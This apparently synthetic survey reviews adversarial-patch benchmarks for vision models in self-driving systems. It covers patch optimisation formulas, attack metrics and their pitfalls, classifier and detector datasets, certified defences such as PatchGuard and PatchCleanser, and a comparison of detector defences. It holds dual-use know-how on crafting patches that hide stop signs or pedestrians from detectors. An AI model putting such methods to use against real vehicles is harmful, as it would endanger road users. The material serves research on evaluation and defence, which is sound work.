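# Benchmarks for robustness to adversarial patches, and whether their results hold for real driving systems

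## Adversarial patches and how robustness to them is measured

An adversarial patch is a pattern, printed or displayed in a limited area of a scene, that an attacker has optimised to make a vision model err. It can be a sticker on a traffic sign, a roadside poster or the print on a T-shirt. Driving systems are the most discussed target, because cars that rely on cameras use neural networks to recognise signs, vehicles and pedestrians, and anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Researchers mostly compare attacks and defences on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with agreed scoring rules. Benchmarks are cheaper and easier to repeat than tests with real cars. How well a benchmark score predicts a car's behaviour depends partly on what the score measures.

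Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the term and the general method in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a widely used image-recognition network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a small printed sticker beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, had far less effect. Others had already made spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers for stop signs, but each was designed for a particular face or object. The toaster patch was universal, meaning that it could be made without knowing the scene in advance.

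Most earlier research on adversarial examples concerned faint changes spread over a whole image. There the attacker may alter every pixel of an image $x$, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that a person sees no difference. A patch attack changes few pixels and may change them without limit:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

Here $p$ contains the patch's pixels, $m$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a driving system, a patch is a more realistic threat than an attack that alters the whole image, because an attacker with only a printer can make a patch but can't change each pixel of every camera frame.

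### Optimising for an unknown viewpoint

A patch on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles, in sun and in shade. The attacker therefore looks for the patch that does the most damage on average over many sampled conditions:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;l\sim L,\;t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(p,x,l,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image drawn from a collection $X$, $l$ is a position drawn from a distribution $L$, and $t$ is a combination of size, angle and lighting drawn from a distribution $T$. The operator $A$ transforms the patch according to $l$ and $t$ and pastes it into the image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output of the model $f$ diverges from the correct answer $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these draws, and $p^{*}$ is the patch with the highest average loss. Brown and colleagues used a targeted version,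 which maximises the probability of one chosen wrong label, such as "toaster".

This averaging is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) because earlier adversarial images often stopped working once the camera moved. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern and took 100 photographs of it from varied viewpoints. An image classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two.

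Choosing $T$ means guessing which conditions will occur in the real world. Athalye and colleagues sampled camera distance, rotation, lighting, sensor noise and their printer's colour errors, and acknowledged that this only approximates real conditions. They also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger visible change. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) sampled far fewer conditions for their benchmark, *ImageNet-Patch*. They optimised its patches over shifts in position and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, with size and lighting fixed.

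### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image or crop. Brown and colleagues suspected that their patch works because a network limited to one label learns to pick the most conspicuous item in view. They expected a detector, which can label many objects at once, to detect a toaster but still detect the other objects.

Driving systems need detectors to locate objects. An attack can either make a detector miss a real object (a hiding attack) or make it detect an object that is not there (an appearing attack). *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector first proposes many candidate boxes. Each box has a score for whether it holds any object and a score for each class, and the product of the two is the box's confidence. The detector discards boxes below a confidence threshold,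 removes near-duplicates, and outputs the rest. A hiding attack can therefore succeed by lowering the confidence below the threshold, which an engineer chose, without making the object unrecognisable.

Evaluators score a detector's output by comparing each predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

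### What the scores count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases handled correctly without the patch that fail with it. A case may be an image, a video frame or a whole drive, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. It also depends on what counts as failure. Pintor and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the model gave the patch's intended label, and separately measured robust accuracy, the share of patched images that still get the right label. Models trained to resist other kinds of attack almost never gave the intended label, so their ASR was close to zero, even though the patches reduced their accuracy about as much as that of standard models.

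For detectors, many studies report the false negative rate (FNR), the share of all real objects that the detector misses. The FNR includes objects the detector would have missed anyway, so it can greatly overstate a patch's effect. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and reported an ASR of 71.2% for one attack on the detector YOLO v2, averaged over nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, the detector found neither the patched sign nor the clean one. Over the four nearer bands, it missed the patched sign about 35% of the time and the clean sign about 24%. The published 71.2% is therefore a false negative rate, and most of the misses it counts would have happened without the patch.

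The confidence threshold matters just as much. Suppose a detector examines ten photographs, each with one stop sign, and draws one well-placed box in each, with these (invented) confidences:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Patch | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

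With a threshold of 0.7, the detector finds nine signs without the patch and loses eight of them with it, an ASR of 89%. With a threshold of 0.3, it finds all ten and loses one, an ASR of 10%. The patch, the photographs and the network's output are the same in both cases. A low threshold also lets through more false boxes, and braking for a sign that isn't there is dangerous too. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of patched road signs, fixes the threshold at the value that best balanced misses against false alarms on separate images.

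They also reported mean average precision (mAP), which avoids committing to one confidence threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

$$AP=\sum_i (R_{i+1}-R_i)\,P_{i+1},$$

where $R$ is recall and $P$ precision at successive thresholds, and mAP is its mean over classes. The price of averaging is that mAP depends on how the boxes rank and ignores their absolute confidence. In the example above, if the detector draws no false boxes, average precision is 100% both with and without the patch, although a car running at a threshold of 0.7 would miss nine of the ten patched signs.

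The opposite error also occurs. Cao and colleagues showed patched images in which mAP fell almost to zero even though every pedestrian still had at least one box. The patch had broken one good box into several fragments, or shrunk it to the person's upper body, and none of the resulting boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. ASR has the same flaw when it uses the same matching rule. They argue that a car would brake even if it detected only half of a pedestrian, and propose a stricter measure, which counts an image as a success for the attacker only if at least one person in it overlaps with no predicted box. This measure is closer to what matters on a road, though the claim about braking is an assumption about how the rest of the car behaves. The measure also gives the attacker more chances to succeed in crowded images, because only one person has to be missed.

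All these figures record what a particular attack achieved, so a better attack can make them worse. Certified robust accuracy, by contrast, is the share of test images for which a defence provably keeps the right label under any patch of a stated size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this guarantee by masking parts of the image in turn, with the masks arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it lies. If the classifier labels the masked copies differently, a second round of masks identifies a copy whose label can be trusted. When the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch of that size can change the final label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certified robust accuracy was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, while accuracy on unpatched images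 was 83.9%.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% in the same setting with a single round of masks. The method makes masked copies of the image that together hide every possible patch position exactly $k$ times. When the predictions for these copies disagree, it returns the label that occurs $k$ times. The higher figure deserves some caution because it is not obvious what happens if an attacker steers $k$ of the copies that don't fully hide the patch to one wrong label. Xiang and colleagues added their second round to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

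Such a certificate also provides little information about the image a camera captures at a given moment. Xiang and colleagues compute it on clean, labelled test images and offer it as an estimate of robustness, with no guarantee for individual real-world images. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defences can never certify an input that already carries a successful patch, even when they restore its correct label. Its own method can certify such inputs, and reaches 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide.

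### From a detector to a moving car

A conventional driving system works in stages. The camera supplies a stream of frames, and the detector draws boxes around objects in each one. The tracker links boxes that belong to the same object across frames, so it can keep track of a sign even if the detector misses it for a few frames. The planner sets a path and a speed, and the controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The car then moves, which changes the camera's view. Many vehicles also use radar, laser scanners or maps, any of which may supply information the camera missed.

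A component-level result describes the output of one link in this chain, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a sign. A system-level result describes what the vehicle does, such as running a stop line. The two can differ because the vehicle's behaviour also depends on when the misses occur. Suppose two patches each hide a sign in half the frames of an approach, so their component-level ASR is identical. If one hides it in every other frame, the tracker will probably bridge the gaps. If the other hides it continuously from well before the braking point, the car may never register the sign. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks and defences for driving systems, found system-level tests in only 16 of the 63 entries it tabulated. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%.

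Tests also differ in whether the driving system's decisions affect its later sensor input. *AD²* (2026) describes an open-loop test as one in which the system processes recorded sensor data and evaluators compare its output with what an expert driver did. A wrong steering command does not change the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move the vehicle, in simulation or on a track, and this changes the sensor data it receives next. Small errors can then grow, or the system can recover from them.

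*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in language, points out that simulated drives deviate from the reference route even without an attack, which complicates measuring a success rate. It therefore subtracts the deviation of an unattacked run and counts a success only if the remaining deviation averages above a threshold over a sustained period. A brief deviation might be noise, and averaging over the whole drive would dilute a failure that builds up late.

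Finally, an evaluation must specify what the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights, and gives a rough estimate of the worst case. A black-box transfer attack optimises the patch on one model and uses it on another whose internals are unknown. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by optimising a patch on four ImageNet classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Someone who wants to fool a commercial car usually doesn't know the model's internals, unless the maker has published the model or the attacker has extracted it. Yet two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues were white-box.

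### Three meanings of "predict"

In the strictest sense, a benchmark predicts a driving system's behaviour if attack success rates match in both settings. For example, an attack that works on 60% of benchmark images would also work in about 60% of real encounters. Checking this requires both tests to use the same unit, threshold and definition of failure.

A benchmark could instead get only the ranking right. If three attacks succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time on images and 45%, 30% and 15% on the road, the benchmark's rates are twice the real ones, but a developer could still use it to pick the most robust detector or the most dangerous attack. Hingun and colleagues test these separately when they compare simple synthetic images of signs with more realistic ones, checking both whether the success rates are equal and whether they rank the signs in the same order.

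A benchmark's results could also hold in the weaker sense that they correctly show whether a danger exists. This may be the sense that matters to a regulator or a manufacturer, and a benchmark can fail to meet it even when its component-level measurements are accurate. Wang and colleagues fed the detection rates from their filmed stop signs, including those behind the 71.2%, into a simulated driving system at 25 to 35 miles per hour, and the car did not cross the stop line in any run.

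## Datasets for classifiers: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and cropped traffic signs

Much of the research on adversarial patches concerns classifiers, which researchers test on a handful of image datasets. Three of the most common are ImageNet, its small subset ImageNette, and CIFAR-10, which contain photographs of animals and everyday objects and are not specific to roads. GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) and LISA, an American dataset, contain traffic signs.

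| Dataset | Origin | Classes | Images | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs from the internet | 1,000 | 1.3 million for training, 50,000 for validation | Varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224 |
| ImageNette | Subset of ImageNet | 10 | 9,469 for training, 3,925 for validation | As ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 2009 | 10 | 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | 32 × 32 |
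| GTSRB | German signs, 2011 | 43 | More than 50,000 | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 |
| LISA | US signs, 2011 | 47 | About 6,000 | 640 × 480 to 1024 × 522 |

The traffic sign figures come from Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner's 2023 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) give a different count for GTSRB, 39,270 images, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, probably because they used a smaller release of the training set. LISA's images are whole road scenes, so anyone testing a classifier on them has to crop the images to the signs first.

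Patch research has used ImageNet from the start, when Brown and colleagues optimised their toaster sticker on ImageNet classifiers. CIFAR-10 suited the first certified defence, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2020, because the training took too much computation for anything but small models and low-resolution images. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) tested their defence *PatchGuard* on ImageNette.

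### The stop-sign stickers

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues introduced attacks using printed stickers on traffic signs. They stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, arranged to resemble graffiti, and a classifier labelled it as a 45 speed limit sign. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the method as a reaction to expectation over transformation, which Eykholt's team considered too limited to model physical conditions. The team used simulated rotations and brightness changes, as well as photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. A mask confined the pattern to the sticker areas, and an extra term in the loss penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

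Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers first in stationary laboratory set-ups and then from a passing car. They attacked two small networks of their own, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. LISA-CNN has only three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They published both models with their code, and later studies adopted the models as standard targets. Of the 19 attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate, 13 used GTSRB and five used LISA.

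Lu and colleagues soon challenged the stop-sign attacks by testing them on two general-purpose detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Neither was fooled. The same group later fooled Faster R-CNN, but on real signs this took large, visible changes to the surface. Success against a small classifier was therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on detectors, and even weaker evidence that it would work on cars on sale. Other researchers later tried the sticker attack on such cars.

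### Why these datasets became the default

Authors most often say they use these benchmarks so that their results can be compared with earlier work. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against a single square patch, placed anywhere in the image, because earlier defences had used that setting. They also used the usual patch sizes of 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels for ImageNet and 0.4% and 2.4% for CIFAR-10. Lyu and colleagues kept these sizes for CertMask, and describe ImageNette as useful for quick experiments and CIFAR-10 as convenient for controlled ones. For GTSRB, Pavlitska and colleagues cite its age and the separation of sign classification from sign detection, which has its own sister dataset.

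The way researchers work suggests two further reasons. First, trained models are already available. Xiang and colleagues started from networks that others had trained on ImageNet, which saved them from training on 1.3 million images. Second, a fixed image size makes it easy to state how large a patch the attacker may use. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a square patch covering 2% of the image is always about 32 pixels wide. On a road, the share of the camera's view that a sticker covers changes with its distance.

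Benchmarks conventionally assume one square patch, which excludes the attack that made traffic signs popular in this research, because Eykholt's team used several stickers. The number and shape of the patches affect the scores. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the pixels, but only 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. They certified 68.2% against a 1% square, but 49.8% when they allowed a single rectangle of any shape covering up to 1%.

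### How certification works

PatchGuard limits how many of a network's features a patch can corrupt. A convolutional network computes features at many positions in a grid, and each feature depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard network, this region is 483 pixels wide, so even a small patch lies within the receptive field of most features. When Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a patch covering 3% of the image, it mislabelled 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs. For PatchGuard they used BagNet-17, whose features each depend on a square only 17 pixels wide, so a patch can corrupt only the features in a small window of the grid.

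For each class, PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence for that class and adds up the rest. Let $u_c(i)\ge 0$ be the evidence for class $c$ at position $i$ in the clean image, and let $w$ be a window that a patch might corrupt. For a wrong class $c$, the deleted window contains at least as much evidence as $w$, so the remaining total cannot exceed the clean evidence outside $w$. For the true class $y$, the worst the attacker can do is erase all evidence in $w$, after which the defence itself deletes another window $v$ of genuine evidence. No patch can succeed if, for every $w$ and every wrong class $c$,

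$$\sum_{i\notin w\cup v}u_y(i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i\notin w}u_c(i).$$

The price is accuracy. Without any defence, BagNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly and ResNet-50 labels 76.1%.

PatchCleanser avoids this loss because it masks pixels and works with any classifier. It applies masks in two rounds and accepts a minority label from the first round only if every second mask leaves that label unchanged. If the first mask hides the whole patch, only genuine pixels remain, so a second mask should not change the label. If the first mask misses the patch, at least one of the second masks will hide it and restore the true label, so the predictions will disagree.

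With few masks, each has to be wider than the patch, or a patch could lie across the gap between two of them. For a patch of width $p$ and a step of $s$ pixels between masks, the required width is

$$m=p+s-1.$$

For a 32-pixel patch, the default grid of 6 × 6 masks gives a stride of $s=33$ pixels and a mask width of $m=64$ pixels. Two masks can hide about 16% of the image, and the image counts as certified only if the classifier is right for all 666 combinations of masks. Certification doesn't involve running an attack, so the score measures how well a classifier recognises clean images with large areas masked.

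Xiang and colleagues found that masking took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, but certified robust accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. A camera that records 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some frames or spreading the work over several processors.

### Certified scores on ImageNet and on traffic signs

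The table below gives results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Clipped BagNet and De-randomized Smoothing are early defences that, like PatchGuard, limit how much of the image each part of the network can use. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The PatchCURE figures come from tests by Zhou and colleagues.

| Defence | Year | Accuracy without a patch | Certified robust accuracy |
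|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomized Smoothing | 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 2024 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask | 2025 | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert | 2026 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Certified accuracy rose most when PatchCleanser removed the restriction to small receptive fields. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than PatchGuard's accuracy on images with no patch.

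CertMask has the highest score, 75.5%, but this is close to the scores of defences with a weaker guarantee, which adds to the doubt about its single round of masks. These defences guarantee only that they will either return the right label or raise an alarm. This is easier to prove, and an attacker can still force the system to give no answer. Xiang and colleagues obtained 74.3% for one such defence, Minority Reports, with the same patch size. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% and 73.6% for a newer one, depending on the network. Among the defences that Lyu and colleagues compare with their own, the best score on this test is 64.9%, for a version of PatchCleanser with improved training.

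MRCert scores lower because it also aims to certify patched inputs, which is harder. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8% of the patched images, and PatchCURE did so for none. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, that the true label stays among the $k$ most likely ones. It covers GTSRB as well as ImageNet, but the guarantee is of little use to a car if those $k$ labels include speed limits of both 30 and 80.

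The choice of dataset can change a score as much as the choice of defence. With the same network and a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images and 96.4% of ImageNette images. ImageNette contains the same kind of photographs, but the network has to distinguish only ten classes instead of a thousand.

Traffic signs have few classes but are still difficult to certify. Saxena and colleagues combined PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers on GTSRB. For a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, it certified 1.7% of the images with a small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. The classes often differ only in a small symbol at the centre, which a single mask can hide. For the small network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit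 signs in the sample, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask hides the digits.

They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, and the certified share rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The earlier scores were very low partly because these classifiers had not yet been trained on partly covered images, as PatchCleanser's original classifiers had. This makes 60.0% the fairer figure to compare with PatchCleanser's other scores, though it is still below the 78.8% of CIFAR-10 images that PatchCleanser certified with a ResNet at the same patch size.

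Saxena and colleagues also ran an actual attack, optimising a patch for each image against the undefended network. The normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 76.6%. Adding PatchCleanser lowered it further, to 74.6%, because the network misclassified the masked signs. With the new training, the defended network reached 85.7%. The patches were digital and were not optimised against the defence.

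### ImageNet-Patch and the problem of fixed patches

Certificates exist only for defences designed to allow them. To test an ordinary classifier, a developer has to attack it, and optimising patches for every new model is slow. Pintor and colleagues made ImageNet-Patch so that developers could skip this step. It has ten ready-made patches, each meant to make a classifier output one label, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They pasted each patch onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs with random shifts and rotations, which gives 50,000 test images. The patches are 50 pixels wide and cover about 5% of the image.

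To make patches that work on unfamiliar models, they optimised each one on three networks at once, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{l,t}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\mathcal{L}\big(f_m(A(p,x_j,l,t)),\,\hat{y}\big)\right]$$

Here $f_m$ is one of the three networks, $x_j$ is one of 20 training photographs and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula. Minimising the summed loss favours a pattern that pushes all three networks towards $\hat{y}$.

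Accuracy fell from 56–70% to 9–29% on these three networks, and from about 70–74% to 41–54% on three other standard networks. The accuracy of one model trained on far more images fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%.

Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models and found that those with higher accuracy on clean images generally had higher accuracy on patched ones. The relation was nearly linear when the patches were random patterns. It was weaker when the patches were optimised, mainly because models with adversarial training kept more of their accuracy than the trend predicted. Training with artificially altered images did not generally help. Much of the ranking therefore matches the ranking by clean accuracy, and the benchmark is most informative about models that depart from the trend.

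A fixed set of patches can't show what an attacker would achieve by adapting to the model. The patches produced their intended label in 43.1% of images on ResNet18, one of the networks used to make them, and in 1.7% on MobileNet, which was not. MobileNet may be harder to fool, or it may simply differ from those networks. Adaptation can make a large difference, as in the PatchGuard study, where a smaller patch optimised on ResNet-50 itself defeated that model almost every time. A developer could also train a model to ignore the ten published patches without making it any safer against others. A good result on the benchmark is therefore little evidence of safety, though a poor one does expose a weakness. Pintor and colleagues accordingly offer it as a quick first check.

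### What a cropped sign leaves out

GTSRB is closer to driving than photographs of everyday objects, but its images still differ from a car's view. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, note that many are centred and fairly clean crops. An onboard camera records signs that are small, seen at an angle and surrounded by clutter. Some GTSRB classes have many more images than others, and the brightness is skewed, so a model may learn a narrow range of exposures and do worse when a camera adjusts to different light. For their own tests, the researchers pasted GTSRB signs onto backgrounds from the camera they planned to use.

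The uneven classes can also make an average score misleading. Speed limits made up about a third of the images that Saxena and colleagues tested. If a defence failed on every example of a rare sign, the overall score would hardly change, even if that sign mattered most at a junction.

GTSRB represents distance only weakly. The smallest crops are 15 pixels wide, presumably from signs far away, but researchers resize every crop to one size before they add the patch. Saxena and colleagues gave ResNet-50 images 128 pixels wide with patches 20 pixels wide. On an original 15-pixel crop, a sticker of that relative size would span little more than two pixels, and the camera could not have recorded its pattern. Adding the patch after resizing therefore makes certificates cautious, since they cover patterns that no distant sticker could produce, and it exaggerates attack success rates.

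The largest omission in these datasets is the task of finding the sign. A classifier's certificate applies only if the frame has already been cropped correctly, but a patch might make the detector miss the sign or draw the box in the wrong place. *PatchDEMUX* extends PatchCleanser to images with several objects by checking whether each class is present, but it still outputs only labels, not positions.

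Separate images also do not show what happens as a car moves. A defence that certifies 60% of test images does not necessarily make 60% of approaches to a sign safe. Successive frames of the same sign look alike, so the defence may certify every frame of an easy sign and none of a difficult one.

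## Datasets for detectors: photographs of people, everyday scenes and roads

To test whether a patch hides a sign or a person from a detector, researchers need whole photographs with a box drawn around every object. They mostly use three general collections, INRIA Person, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and less often use recordings made for driving research.

| Dataset | Contents | Patch question it serves |
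|---|---|---|
| INRIA Person | About 900 photographs of mostly upright, full-body people, 288 of them for testing | Can a patch hide a person? |
| PASCAL VOC | Everyday photographs with 20 classes, including people and cars but no road signs | Does a patch made on other photographs still work? |
| COCO | More than 100,000 everyday photographs with 80 classes, including people, cars and stop signs | Can a patch hide a person or a stop sign from a widely used detector? |
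| KITTI | Camera and laser recordings from a car in and around Karlsruhe | Does a patch still work in a car's view of the road? |
| BDD100K | 100,000 dashboard video clips from the US | Does it work in varied weather and light? |
| nuScenes | 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, radar and a laser scanner | Does it work on a car with several cameras and other sensors? |
| Cityscapes | 5,000 finely labelled street images, mostly from German cities | Can a patch mislead a model that labels every pixel? |
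| Mapillary | Street photographs from around the world | Does a patch work on real signs of many types and sizes? |
| ARTS | US road images with labelled traffic signs | Can a patch hide a speed-limit sign? |

Hingun and colleagues built their REAP benchmark on Mapillary's signs, and recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo serve mainly as material for reconstructed scenes.

The general photographs are much smaller than the road images. Cao and colleagues found that images containing people average 631 × 647 pixels in INRIA and 574 × 485 in COCO, compared with 1,280 × 720 in BDD100K and 1,600 × 900 in nuScenes. Pedestrians still fill less of the frame in the road images because most are far from the car.

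### How a surveillance dataset became a default

The first patches against detectors could work without touching their targets. Liu and colleagues made one that, placed anywhere in an image, could make the detector miss every object. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), such patches lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%.

INRIA entered patch research through *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), who wanted to hide a person from a security camera. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which share one shape and have an obvious place for a patch. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so Thys and colleagues optimised a single patch over photographs of many people. At each step they pasted the current patch onto everyone whom the detector YOLOv2 had found, with random changes in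 size, angle and lighting. They then ran the detector again and adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce the loss

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}.$$

Here $L_{nps}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, where objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

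At a confidence threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 still found 26.5% of the people it had found without a patch when the patch was designed to lower objectness. It found 77.6% when the patch lowered only the score for the class "person", and 87.1% when the patch was random noise. Thys and colleagues also printed the patch about 40 centimetres wide and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked well when held in the right position, but give no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

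Thys and colleagues chose INRIA because its full-body pedestrians resemble what a surveillance camera records. COCO and PASCAL VOC were less suitable because their labels count even a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for the patch. Neither reason relates to driving. They even expected footage from the target's own surroundings to produce a better patch than a general dataset.

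Later researchers continued to use INRIA when studying attacks on autonomous driving. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised their patches on INRIA and tested them on COCO and PASCAL VOC. On COCO, the average mAP of three detectors was 28.3% with their patch and 50.5% with a plain white one. They also tested the patch in a driving simulator and printed it for physical tests, but they show only example images from these tests, without scores.

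Cao and colleagues also made their patches on INRIA, partly for a fair comparison with earlier attacks. Their other reasons are that large images take far more computation, that road scenes are too uniform to produce patches that work elsewhere, and that high-resolution road datasets are rarely public. The last reason is weak, since they tested on seven such datasets. An attacker could make patches on those road datasets, and Cao and colleagues accept that these patches might be stronger in road scenes. Patches made on INRIA may therefore understate the threat to cars.

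Results differ even when patches are trained on the same images. Zhu and colleagues found that the 2019 patch lowered average mAP more than T-SEA, a 2023 attack designed to transfer between detectors. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on all eight detectors they compared. The two teams used different test images, and their copies of the patches were made with different versions of YOLO. Winter, Martini and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026) that such inconsistent testing is one reason defences for detectors lag behind those for classifiers, though their own benchmark does not include patches.

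### COCO and the stop sign

COCO's main advantage is that detectors already trained on it are free to download and recognise both people and stop signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used two such detectors to make patches for stop signs. COCO has no class for speed-limit signs, so they had to train their own detectors for those on ARTS. They chose both datasets because earlier studies had used them.

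That difference in effort probably helps explain why stop signs dominate. Wang, Xie and colleagues listed six studies that had demonstrated attacks on traffic signs with printed patches or posters, and five of them had used only stop signs in their physical tests. The team also used stop signs when it re-evaluated these attacks, because they were the most common target.

Each choice makes a study easier to compare with earlier ones, but together they leave little evidence about other signs. A stop sign has a distinctive outline and one design, whereas speed-limit signs differ from each other only in their digits. An attack that works on one may not work on the other. When the same team tested production cars, two attacks hid a stop sign from one car model but failed to hide a speed-limit sign from it.

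### A common test for defences

Researchers had also tested their defences with different attacks, settings and patch positions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They ran eight of the attacks against every detector and the other five against one or two, producing 94 types of patch.

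The team drew 1,000 base photographs of people at random from the test sets of INRIA and COCO, according to the paper's supplement, and scaled or padded them to 416 × 416 pixels. With 94 patches, this gives 94,000 images but far fewer distinct scenes. Nearly all the patches are hiding attacks, pasted onto every person in the photograph. For appearing attacks, the team put patches into scenes without people to make the detector detect a person.

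The table below covers the nine defences that offer no formal guarantee. It shows the average precision (AP) for people under hiding attacks, averaged over the 11 detectors. The last column gives the lowest AP for any combination of patch and detector.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | No patch | Patched, mean | Patched, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7% | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | Looks for areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
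| PAD | Looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches as if they were objects | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | Adds "patch" to the detector's classes | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Outlines patches with a trained network | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | Looks for dense, irregular detail | 87.9% | 58.9% | 19.0% |
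| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong signals inside the detector | 91.0% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Locates and repaints patches with an image generator | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% |

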